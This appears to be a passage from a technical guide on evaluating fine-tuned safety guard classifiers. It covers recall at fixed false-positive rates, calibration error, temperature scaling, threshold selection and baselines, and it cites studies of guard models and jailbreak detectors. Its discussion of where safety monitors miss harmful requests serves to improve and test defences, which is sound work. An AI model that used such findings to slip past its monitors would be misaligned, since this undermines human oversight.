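Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 2.326, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. Recall is the share of harmful texts above the threshold, which is $\Phi(d - 2.326)$. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.090 and recall is $\Phi(d - 3.090)$.

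| Distance $d$ | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |

In this model, even with an AUC of 0.92, a classifier still misses almost two thirds of harmful texts at an FPR of 1%. Raising the AUC to 0.98 doubles the recall at that FPR.

Real scores rarely form two normal distributions with equal spreads, but that model is a useful reference point. ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.939 in Llorente-Saguer's tests. Under the model, that AUC corresponds to means 2.19 standard deviations apart and a recall of about 0.44 at an FPR of 1%, but he measured a recall of only 0.304. A shortfall like this is a reason to look for an unusually long tail of high-scoring harmless texts.

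### How AUC can rise while recall at 1% FPR falls

If the two classes have different spreads, fine-tuning can raise the AUC and still make a strict filter worse. Let the harmless scores stay at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before training, the harmful scores have mean 2.2 and standard deviation 2, and afterwards they have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. With a harmful mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formulas become

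$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \text{recall at 1\% FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - 2.326}{\sigma}\right)$$

The AUC rises from 0.84 to 0.92, while recall at an FPR of 1% falls from about 47% to 37%.

The histograms show that harmful texts' scores are widely spread before training. About 14% are below 0 (the average score for harmless texts), which hurts the AUC, but 18% are above 4, where there are almost no harmless texts. Training narrows the spread, leaving about 2% below 0 and 2% above 4. This removes most of the low scores that hurt the AUC, but it also means the classifier can catch far fewer harmful texts with almost no false alarms.

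The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.6%, so the fine-tuned model is the better choice only for an operator who can tolerate a higher rate than that. At an FPR of 10%, it catches 76% of harmful texts and the original catches 68%. At 0.1%, it catches 14% and the original catches 33%.

Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safety examples that include written reasoning, then tested it with and without reasoning before the verdict. When the model reasoned first, fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 2.9% but lowered its recall at 1% FPR by 15.7% (presumably percentage points). When it answered directly, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.1% but raised recall at 1% FPR by 8.2%. In both cases, an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether fine-tuning improved a filter limited to 1% FPR. Accuracy depends on one threshold,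 so these figures don't prove that the ROC curves from before and after fine-tuning crossed.

The ROC curves for a different model, the 8-billion-parameter hallucination detector Lynx, visibly cross. Reasoning gives the larger area under the curve, but answering directly gives higher recall at FPRs below 1%. The plot's logarithmic FPR axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much width as 10% to 100%. On a linear axis, the crossing would be squeezed into the left edge of the plot.

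### Reading the shapes

A histogram's shape suggests an explanation but seldom proves it. Humps and gaps can also appear or disappear when the axis changes from probability to log-odds, so each explanation needs a separate check.

If both classes' scores shift in the same direction by about the same amount, fine-tuning probably hasn't changed the ranking much. One way to check for a shift is to keep the old threshold, measure the FPR on the new scores, and divide it by the FPR that the threshold is supposed to give. Shire and Kim report this ratio for their probes, where 1 means that the threshold is on target. They count a probe as damaged if an update to the underlying model at least doubles or at least halves its false positives. A ratio far from 1 is consistent with a shift in both classes, but it could also occur if only the scores of harmless texts moved. The next step is to adjust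 the threshold until the FPR returns to its old value. If recall also returns to its old value, and this holds at several FPRs, a shift in both classes is the likely explanation.

Scores that pile up at 0 and 1 may just be a display problem. If the scores are distinct, a log-odds axis spreads them into an ordinary hump, and they still rank the texts usefully. If many texts have identical scores, the pile remains, and no threshold can separate those texts. Counting the texts that share the highest score distinguishes the two cases, and recall at 1% FPR shows how much damage the ties do. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had nearly all its scores at the two ends and kept only about a tenth of its recall at that FPR.

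Chegini and colleagues found a similar pile-up of scores. With reasoning, most scores from their fine-tuned safety model were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and recall at 1% FPR was 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. They blame overconfidence. To show how it develops, they stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the score. For one harmless prompt, the model's estimate of the chance that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score of all false positives also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because false positives are by definition harmless texts that ended with high scores, so their average was likely to rise.

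Extreme scores also can't fully explain the lost recall. Multiplying every log-odds by three would make any classifier look much more confident without changing its ROC curve. Recall at 1% FPR falls only if some harmless texts now score at least as high as harmful ones they used to score below. The log-odds histograms that Chegini and colleagues drew for another model, QwQ-32B, are more helpful here because they show both classes on one scale. With reasoning, more harmless texts score in the same range as the harmful ones.

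A second hump of harmful texts at the same scores as the harmless ones suggests that the classifier misses a whole kind of harm. If 80% of the harmful scores are normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the other 20% have the same distribution as the harmless scores, the AUC is about 0.90 and recall at 1% FPR is 76%. A classifier with a single harmful hump and the same AUC would have a recall of only 30%. The single hump would suggest a general weakness, whereas the first classifier works well on most harmful texts but can't tell the rest from harmless ones. Reading a sample of texts from the low hump may show that they share a topic, a language or a style of attack, or that they are harmless texts with the wrong label.

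Recall for each harm category then shows whether the pattern holds beyond the sample. Shire and Kim use such a check in an experiment on attacks that target one category. They call a probe blinded if its recall on that category falls by at least 10 points both at the old threshold and at a new one set on stored calibration data. Requiring a fall at both thresholds helps rule out a simple shift in scores. They also look for cases where the AUC does not reveal the fall, which can easily happen when the category is a small part of the test set.

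A long tail of high-scoring harmless texts usually means that the classifier reacts to surface features. Reading the highest-scoring 1% of harmless texts is quick and will also turn up labelling errors. A second check is to measure the FPR on prompts that only look dangerous. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) did this with PHTest, which contains questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of its harmless prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 20%, and Llama Guard 3 only 5%. The paper also tested harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions). Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, although the second figure represents only 12 flagged prompts.

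Isolated spikes at regular intervals usually come from rounding, which may happen in the script that saved the scores or in the number format the model runs in. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, and logits between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. Counting the distinct scores and recalculating them from unrounded logits will show whether the spikes are real. Recalculation won't help if the model itself produces round numbers. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Without reasoning, recall at 1% FPR averaged 10.0% with the stated numbers and 30.6% with token probabilities. On five of the nine test sets, the stated numbers gave a recall of zero. This happens when more than 1% of harmless texts share the highest score, because any threshold low enough to flag a text then flags more than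 1% of the harmless ones.

### Are the probabilities right?

A histogram with most scores near 0 or 1 looks like the work of a classifier that is nearly always sure. Whether it deserves to be sure is a question of calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each text, take the probability the classifier gives to its own verdict, so that a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Sort the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct:

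$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of texts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 600 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.97 and 87% are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The expected calibration error (ECE) can miss overconfidence in one verdict when underconfidence in the other cancels it out, which matters for safety classifiers. At a confidence of 90%, for example, the "unsafe" verdicts might be right 80% of the time and the "safe" verdicts always. If there are equally many of each, the bin's accuracy is 90% and it contributes nothing to the ECE. Calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each verdict avoids this.

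In 2024, Liu and colleagues published an early survey of guard models' calibration. They tested nine models on twelve public datasets, using only the labels safe and unsafe. Six of the models judged prompts and all nine judged responses. Liu and colleagues plotted the confidences for one set of prompts, where most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. No model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) below 11% on either task.

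WildGuard's often-quoted result on adversarial prompts, an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%, shows that a high F1 doesn't guarantee good calibration, but it's a strange example of overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% on harmful prompts means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, because confidence never exceeds 100%. If both figures follow the published definitions, most of the 34.9% must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

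Newer measurements by Lek and colleagues cover thirteen guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. These are some of the averages:

| | Area under precision-recall curve | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4% | 25.8% |

Of the thirteen guards, Qwen3Guard is best at ranking texts but eighth on calibration, while Llama Guard 3 is ninth on ranking and second on calibration. Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable ECE of 12.7%, but its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, is more than twice that of any other guard. It must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence. These barely affect ECE, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

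These ECEs are lower than those of Liu and colleagues, but some of the models are the same, so the difference isn't a sign of progress. On the OpenAI moderation prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 33.8% in the older measurements and 20.6% in the newer ones. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, the figures are 14.5% and 7.7%. Both teams describe the same measure, so the difference may come from prompt templates, binning or details of the code. A single model's ECE also varies between datasets, from 3% to 27% for Qwen3Guard in the newer measurements. A before-and-after comparison should therefore calculate both ECEs with the same script on the same texts.

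In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) fine-tuned each of six guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response, without using safety labels, and compared results on BeaverTails before and after. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 25.6% to 18.3%, and its F1 rose slightly. The ECE of Granite Guardian 8B rose from 8.7% to 12.7%, although its F1 also rose, from 0.800 to 0.810. The ECE of the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian nearly doubled, from 4.7% to 8.9%. These increases are hard to reconcile with Pinneri and Louizos's statement that training maintains Granite's calibration.

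### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a single positive number $T$ before turning it back into a probability:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell/T}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One chooses the $T$ that minimises log loss on validation data, as *UniGuard* (2026) does with a held-out part of its own dataset. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. With $T = 3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 because its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 1.5. On a log-odds axis, the whole histogram shrinks towards zero by a factor of three.

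Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUC don't change. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, because 0.5 corresponds to a log-odds of zero, which remains zero after division. When Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to the original Llama Guard 3 8B, its ECE fell from 25.6% to 17.4%, while its accuracy and F1 stayed the same to four decimal places.

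Thresholds other than 0.5 need converting. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would stop flagging that text. Applying the same formula to 0.8 gives 0.67, the threshold that keeps all the old decisions.

How well temperature scaling works depends on the data used to choose $T$. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature cut a non-reasoning guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues chose each model's $T$ on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets, with much smaller gains. The average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine models, mostly by one to three points, and rose for the ninth. The average ECE on prompts barely changed.

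Temperature scaling also can't correct a shift, because it leaves a log-odds of zero where it is. Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, can shift the scores. It gives the guard a single space as an empty input, then divides the probabilities for a real text by those for the space. For two labels, this amounts to adding the same constant to every log-odds, so the ROC curve again stays the same but the verdicts can change. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method added about 5.3 to every log-odds. Any prompt with an original score above 0.005 then counted as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI moderation prompts, but fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful and flagging everything is correct.

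The best-fitting temperature also shows how fine-tuning changed a classifier's confidence. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Pinneri and Louizos found a $T$ of 5.0 before their training and 3.2 after it, so the model became less overconfident. Their procedure capped $T$ at 5.0, so the true optimum before training may have been higher. For Granite Guardian 8B, $T$ went from 0.96 to 0.57. A value below 1 means the scores are underconfident, which explains this model's higher ECE after training. Scaling with that temperature lowered the ECE from 13.0% to 4.5%, below the original model's ECE with or without scaling.

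## At which thresholds should the two models be compared?

At a threshold of 0.5, fine-tuning seems to transform the classifier in the ten-text example. Recall rises from 40% to 100%, but the false positive rate (FPR) also rises, from 0% to 40%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.38 gives it the same FPR of 40%, and its recall is then 80%. So 40 of the 60 points of extra recall were available without any training, and only 20 came from better ranking. (With five harmful texts, 20 points is a single text, so a real evaluation would also need a significance test.)

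### Splitting a gain in recall

The same split works for any pair of ROC curves. Let $R_0(f)$ be the original model's recall at an FPR of $f$, and $R_1(f)$ the fine-tuned model's. If the two models have FPRs of $f_0$ and $f_1$ at the threshold in use, then

$$R_1(f_1) - R_0(f_0) = \bigl[R_0(f_1) - R_0(f_0)\bigr] + \bigl[R_1(f_1) - R_0(f_1)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is what the original model would gain by flagging more texts, here 80% − 40%. The second is the difference between the two curves at the new FPR, here 100% − 80%.

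One can also compare the curves at the old FPR, which is zero. With a threshold just above 0.95, the fine-tuned model raises no false alarms and catches 60% of harmful texts, against 40% for the original. The gain from ranking is again 20 points, but only by coincidence. At an FPR of 20%, the original catches 60% and the fine-tuned model 100%, a gain of 40 points. Because the gain from ranking depends on the FPR, it should be measured at an FPR the operator would accept.

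Recall can also rise sharply with a small increase in the FPR. *Beyond AUROC* tested a jailbreak detector called MTK, which reads a chat model's activations, on 500 attack prompts with adversarial suffixes. With Llama 2 as the chat model, MTK caught 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The FPRs come from 500 harmless prompts, so the two rates differ by only eleven false alarms. The attack prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, which is presumably why their scores are so close together. A comparison at exactly 5% would have missed this jump, so it helps to report recall at several FPRs around the target.

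### Frozen, matched and tuned thresholds

Published comparisons mostly use one of three designs, and each answers a different question:

| Thresholds | Question | Result on the ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 0.5 | What happens if the new model replaces the old one and nobody adjusts anything? | Recall 40% → 100%, FPR 0% → 40% |
| Matched at an FPR of 20% | Which model catches more for the same false alarms? | Recall 60% → 100% |
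| Tuned for the best F1 | How well does each model do at its own best setting? | F1 0.77 → 0.91 |

Using the same threshold for both models makes sense when the fine-tuned model has to be a drop-in replacement, for example because the threshold is built into software that the team can't change. But it is a poor test of how well each model ranks attacks above safe inputs. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Tev1-0.8B, a small decision model, has an AUC of 0.933 but catches only 9.6% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5. If this were the original model, almost any training that raised its scores would look like a large improvement, even if the ranking were no better.

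Comparing the two models at the same false positive rate (FPR) removes the effect of a general rise in scores. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and set each version's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On 105 held-out harmful requests that a chat model had been willing to answer, recall rose from 0.24 before fine-tuning to 0.89 after.

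Karne also measured how often each guard missed requests that the chat model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The original guard missed 71% of 344 such requests at an FPR of 1%, 30% at 5% and 25% at 10%. At an FPR of 1%, the fine-tuned guard missed 6% of the 88 requests that were not used in training. So even with a threshold loose enough to produce ten times as many false alarms, the original guard would probably still have missed more requests than the fine-tuned one.

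Another of Karne's training runs shows that a frozen threshold can hide poor performance. The harmless examples in that run all contained words associated with harm, and the resulting guard gave between 7% and 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near 1. Reducing the FPR to 1% required raising the threshold to 0.9995, where recall was only 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, this guard would have flagged at least 7% of ordinary prompts.

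Thresholds that give two models the same FPR on one kind of harmless text can give them different FPRs on another. At the thresholds set on WildChat, Karne's original guard flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain words associated with harm, and the fine-tuned guard flagged 9.4%. An operator whose users often write such prompts, for example to ask how to kill a Python process, would notice the difference.

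Comparing the models at the thresholds that maximise their F1 is usually unfair because it leaves them at different FPRs. In the ten-text example, the best threshold is 0.30 for the original model and 0.70 for the fine-tuned one, which gives FPRs of 60% and 20%. False alarms don't lower F1 much here because half the texts are harmful. Even flagging all ten texts would give an F1 of 0.67.

It is also important to tune the thresholds of both models or of neither. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents an ensemble of small neural networks for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports that moving the threshold raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. An evaluator who tuned only the fine-tuned model's threshold could mistake a gain of that size for an effect of training.

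### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three guardrail classifiers and evaluated them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech and harmless counterparts. The classifier built on BERT, a small encoder, had an AUC of 0.956. They gave results at two thresholds, from which the FPRs follow:

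| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.900 |
| 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.705 |

The threshold of 0.48 maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus FPR. The threshold of 0.13 is the lowest score of any harmful text in the test set. Lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 catches the last 14 harmful texts but adds 53 false alarms. Both rows describe the same model, so an evaluator who used 0.48 for "before" and 0.13 for "after" could report a 14-point gain in recall without any training.

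Kezins and colleagues chose both thresholds on the same 200 texts that they used to measure performance, which guarantees a recall of 1.00 at the lower threshold for any classifier. A new harmful text from the same source would have about a 1% chance of scoring below all 100 harmful texts in the set, so some misses are to be expected. They did find misses when they scored a much larger set of harmful ToxiGen texts in another part of the work, where some texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below 0.13.

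A threshold tuned for F1 on the test set has the same problem, though less obviously, and especially when the set is small. The threshold should therefore be tuned on the validation split.

### The argument for using 0.5 everywhere

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers on the same dataset with the same loss function, but the best thresholds by Youden's J were 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. This suggests that a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in different models. There is still a serious argument for using 0.5 as the threshold.

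da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3 on ordinary processors. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every category and every model, partly to stop each model from being tuned to its own best operating point. They also had no suitable data for tuning, because all 1,585 texts in their development set were harmful. On such a set, a lower threshold can flag a text for the wrong category, but it can never raise a false alarm on a harmless text. Tuning would therefore have pushed the thresholds down and increased false alarms without anyone noticing.

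They were right not to tune on that data. But using the same number for every model didn't put the models at the same operating point. These are their results on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless texts:

| | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Student based on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.708 | 0.038 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (the teacher) | 0.736 | 0.048 |
| Student based on DistilBERT | 0.771 | 0.103 |

Among the three models, those that catch more harmful texts also flag more harmless ones, so all three points could lie on a single ROC curve. The Qwen student's smaller number of false alarms, which the paper presents as an advantage over the teacher, may only reflect a higher threshold for flagging text.

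One of their ablations (tests that remove one ingredient of the training at a time) has the same weakness. When they removed the extra weight that training normally gives to examples of rare harm categories, a small convolutional network's recall fell from 0.487 to 0.260 and its FPR fell from 0.167 to 0.090. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues note that the lower FPR isn't a real improvement, because the network flags less of everything. For the same reason, the lower recall may not be a real loss.

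Weighting a category's positive examples by $w$ multiplies the odds that a well-fitted classifier assigns by $w$, so a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted classifier is equivalent to $1/(1+w)$ on the unweighted one. For self-harm, the rarest category, the paper's formula gives a weight of roughly 8, so 0.5 with weighting corresponds to about 0.11 without it. Lowering the unweighted classifier's threshold might therefore have recovered much of the lost recall. The paper's conclusion that weighting is the one decisive part of the recipe needs a comparison at equal FPR.

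The 600 harmless texts would have been enough for such a comparison at a target FPR of about 5%, but not at 1%. Half of them could have been used to set thresholds and the other half to measure the FPR, with 15 false alarms expected in each half at the 5% target. Two thirds of the training corpus was labelled safe, so it should have been easy to set aside a few thousand more harmless texts before training.

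### How to set a threshold from harmless texts

To match two models at an FPR of $\alpha$, collect a set $C$ of harmless texts that appear in neither the training data nor the test split. Score all of them with one model and set the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores, as *Beyond AUROC* does:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\bigr)$$

With 10,000 texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. The evaluator finds the other model's threshold in the same way, using the same texts, and fixes both thresholds before scoring the test split. This step requires no harmful texts.

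The FPRs on the test split will still differ a little from the target, so a report should include them. Karne's two thresholds were both set to flag 1%, but on another 2,000 WildChat prompts the original guard flagged 1.4% and the fine-tuned guard flagged 0.8%. This mismatch doesn't explain the fine-tuned guard's higher recall, because its FPR was lower.

A simpler method is to compare the two models' recall at the same FPR on their test-split ROC curves. This inflates recall much less than searching for the best F1, because only the harmless texts are used to choose the threshold. But it gives no evidence that a threshold chosen in advance would have the same FPR on new data.

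Some models can't be set to an exact FPR. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a guard from OpenAI that reasons before its verdict, are so close to 1 that Karne's threshold for a 1% FPR was within 0.00000001 of 1. Numerical noise then determined some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests got different verdicts on different runs. Karne took the majority verdict of three runs, which is reasonable for an evaluation but would triple the cost of running the model in deployment.

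### How many harmless texts are enough?

At an FPR of 1%, 250 harmless texts produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and 10,000 produce 100. Such a count varies randomly by roughly its square root, which is about 63% of the count in the smaller set and 10% in the larger one.

The same uncertainty affects the threshold. Suppose we set it at the second-highest of 250 harmless scores, to get as close to 1% as possible without exceeding it. If the texts are a random sample of harmless traffic, the true FPR will be between about 0.1% and 2.2% in 95% of cases. With the 100th-highest of 10,000 scores, the range is about 0.8% to 1.2%. Two models nominally matched at 1% on 250 texts could therefore have very different FPRs in use.

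A low FPR on a small test set is also weak evidence that the true FPR is low. If the true FPR is $p$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless texts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that an FPR is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless texts with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

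*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that none of its models with at least 4 billion parameters raised a false alarm on 125 harmless texts, and gives a 95% interval of 0% to 2.9% for the false-alarm rate. The upper end is higher than the $3/n$ bound of 2.4% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability above it, rather than 5%. The paper says this result confirms that these models don't over-block legitimate technical queries with security keywords. But only 50 of the texts were the difficult kind, and for those alone the $3/n$ bound is 6%.

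*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.42%, which is one false alarm in 238 harmless texts. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.01% to 2.3%. Its untrained comparison model flagged 85 of the same texts, so the improvement is clear, but 238 texts are too few to show whether the new rate is nearer 0.1% or 2%.

A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of text. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then measured the FPR on real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's FPR there was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could account for a rate of up to about 9%. Setting the threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR, so the main cause was the kind of prompt.

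With Llama 2, MTK's average recall over twelve families of attacks was 96.5% when its threshold was set on Dolly, but its FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%. When the threshold was set on real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the FPR fell to 5.4% and the average recall to 57.0%. An evaluator who set one model's threshold on Dolly and the other's on ToxicChat could therefore find a difference in recall of almost 40 points between two copies of the same detector.

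### Precision when harm is rare

Precision in live traffic depends on the prevalence $\pi$ as well as on recall and FPR:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million requests, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. The same classifier would have a precision of 99% on a balanced test set:

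| Share of harmful texts | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |

If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the FPR must be about 0.09% for half the flagged requests to be harmful. At that rate, even 10,000 harmless test texts would produce only about nine false alarms. A team may need an FPR that low if it plans to block requests automatically, but 1% or more is probably acceptable if it only sends flagged requests to a second, slower classifier.

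Precision measured on a benchmark can be very misleading. da Cruz Filho and colleagues report a precision above 0.98 for all three models in their table and conclude that almost none of the texts these models block are harmless. But 91% of their test texts were harmful. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and recall and FPR stayed the same, the Qwen student's precision would be about 2%. Many of their harmless texts were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, but even with a tenth of the FPR, precision would be only about 16%.

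F1 depends on precision, so the threshold that maximises it on a balanced test set is usually too low for live traffic. For the BERT classifier, a threshold of 0.48 gave an F1 of 0.90 on the balanced ToxiGen texts. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 1.4%.

### Precision–recall area or ROC area?

Because precision matters when harm is rare, many papers report the area under the precision–recall curve instead of or alongside the area under the ROC curve. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall. A classifier with random scores has an expected area about equal to the prevalence of harm, compared with 0.5 for the ROC curve.

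Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can be deceptive on imbalanced data. When most texts are harmless, readers easily overlook how many false alarms even a low FPR produces. A precision–recall plot shows the effect of these false alarms directly.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues reject the common claim that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is generally a better measure than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for imbalanced data (*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, 2024). They also show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive labels are more common. If a safety test set has a higher share of harmful texts in English than in Bengali, for example, AUPRC could reward better ranking of the English texts more than better ranking of the Bengali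 ones.

*Resolving power* (2023) explains that the ROC and precision–recall areas can rank the two models differently only when the models' curves cross. In that case, the precision–recall area favours the model that does better at low false positive rates, which is usually what a filter needs. But the precision–recall area is estimated less precisely, especially when the sample is small and has few positives.

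The precision–recall area also depends on the mix of texts in the test set. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns that a different mix can change how the classifiers rank. This happens in the earlier example of two normal distributions, where fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 but lowered recall at 1% FPR. With the same two models and ROC curves, fine-tuning raises the precision–recall area from about 0.88 to 0.92 if half the texts are harmful, but lowers it from about 0.43 to 0.27 if 1% are.

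GuardBench, a benchmark that combines 40 safety datasets, ranks guard models by F1. It leaves out the area under the precision–recall curve, which it argues emphasizes precision too much at the expense of recall and so hides important details of performance. This objection has some merit, because a guard can have a large area and still miss most harmful texts at its default threshold. But F1 at the default threshold measures only how a guard performs when the threshold is frozen. It can't show whether a guard with low recall ranks texts badly or just needs a lower threshold.

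A before-and-after comparison needs recall at an FPR that the operator can accept, and neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve can replace it. Where precision matters, it is better to calculate it from recall, FPR and the expected prevalence than to take it from the test set. If the prevalence is unknown, precision can be calculated for a range of plausible values without new measurements.

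## Which baselines show what the fine-tuning itself added?

If a fine-tuned model catches more harmful texts than the original at the same false positive rate (FPR), it ranks texts better at that point on the curve. But a better prompt might have raised recall just as much, and so might a much simpler classifier trained on the same labels. Baselines test these alternatives. Here are invented results for a fine-tuned guard model and six baselines, each with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts:

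| System | Recall at 1% FPR | If the fine-tuned model did no better than this |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, same prompt | 42% | Training didn't help at this FPR |
| Original model, best of ten prompts | 51% | Better wording would have been enough |
| Word-count classifier | 35% | Vocabulary alone would have been enough |
| Linear probe on the original model's activations | 62% | The original model already had the information |
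| Control fine-tune on a public dataset | 55% | Other safety data would have worked as well |
| Another published guard model | 57% | The team could have downloaded a model instead |
| Fine-tuned model | 70% | – |

Fine-tuning added 28 points over the original model with the same prompt. But better prompt wording alone adds 9 points, and the probe comes within 8 points of the fine-tuned model. These gaps overlap, so their sum is not meaningful. For a deployment decision, the most important gap is between the fine-tuned model and the strongest baseline the team could use.

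### The original model with the same prompt

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original isolates the effect of training if both use the same prompt template, scoring code and number format. This is easy to check with LoRA, because a model with a new, untrained adapter should give the same scores as the original, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the two set-ups differ in something other than training.

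OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses this design. OpenAI made the two safeguard models by training its open-weight gpt-oss models further, so that they reason about a written policy and label text under it. The report compares each one with the gpt-oss model it came from:

| Test set and measure | 120b: original → safeguard | 20b: original → safeguard |
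|---|---|---|
| Internal test, multi-policy accuracy | 32.5% → 46.3% | 32.1% → 43.6% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, F1 | 80.4% → 82.9% | 78.7% → 82.9% |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 76.7% → 79.3% | 75.9% → 79.9% |

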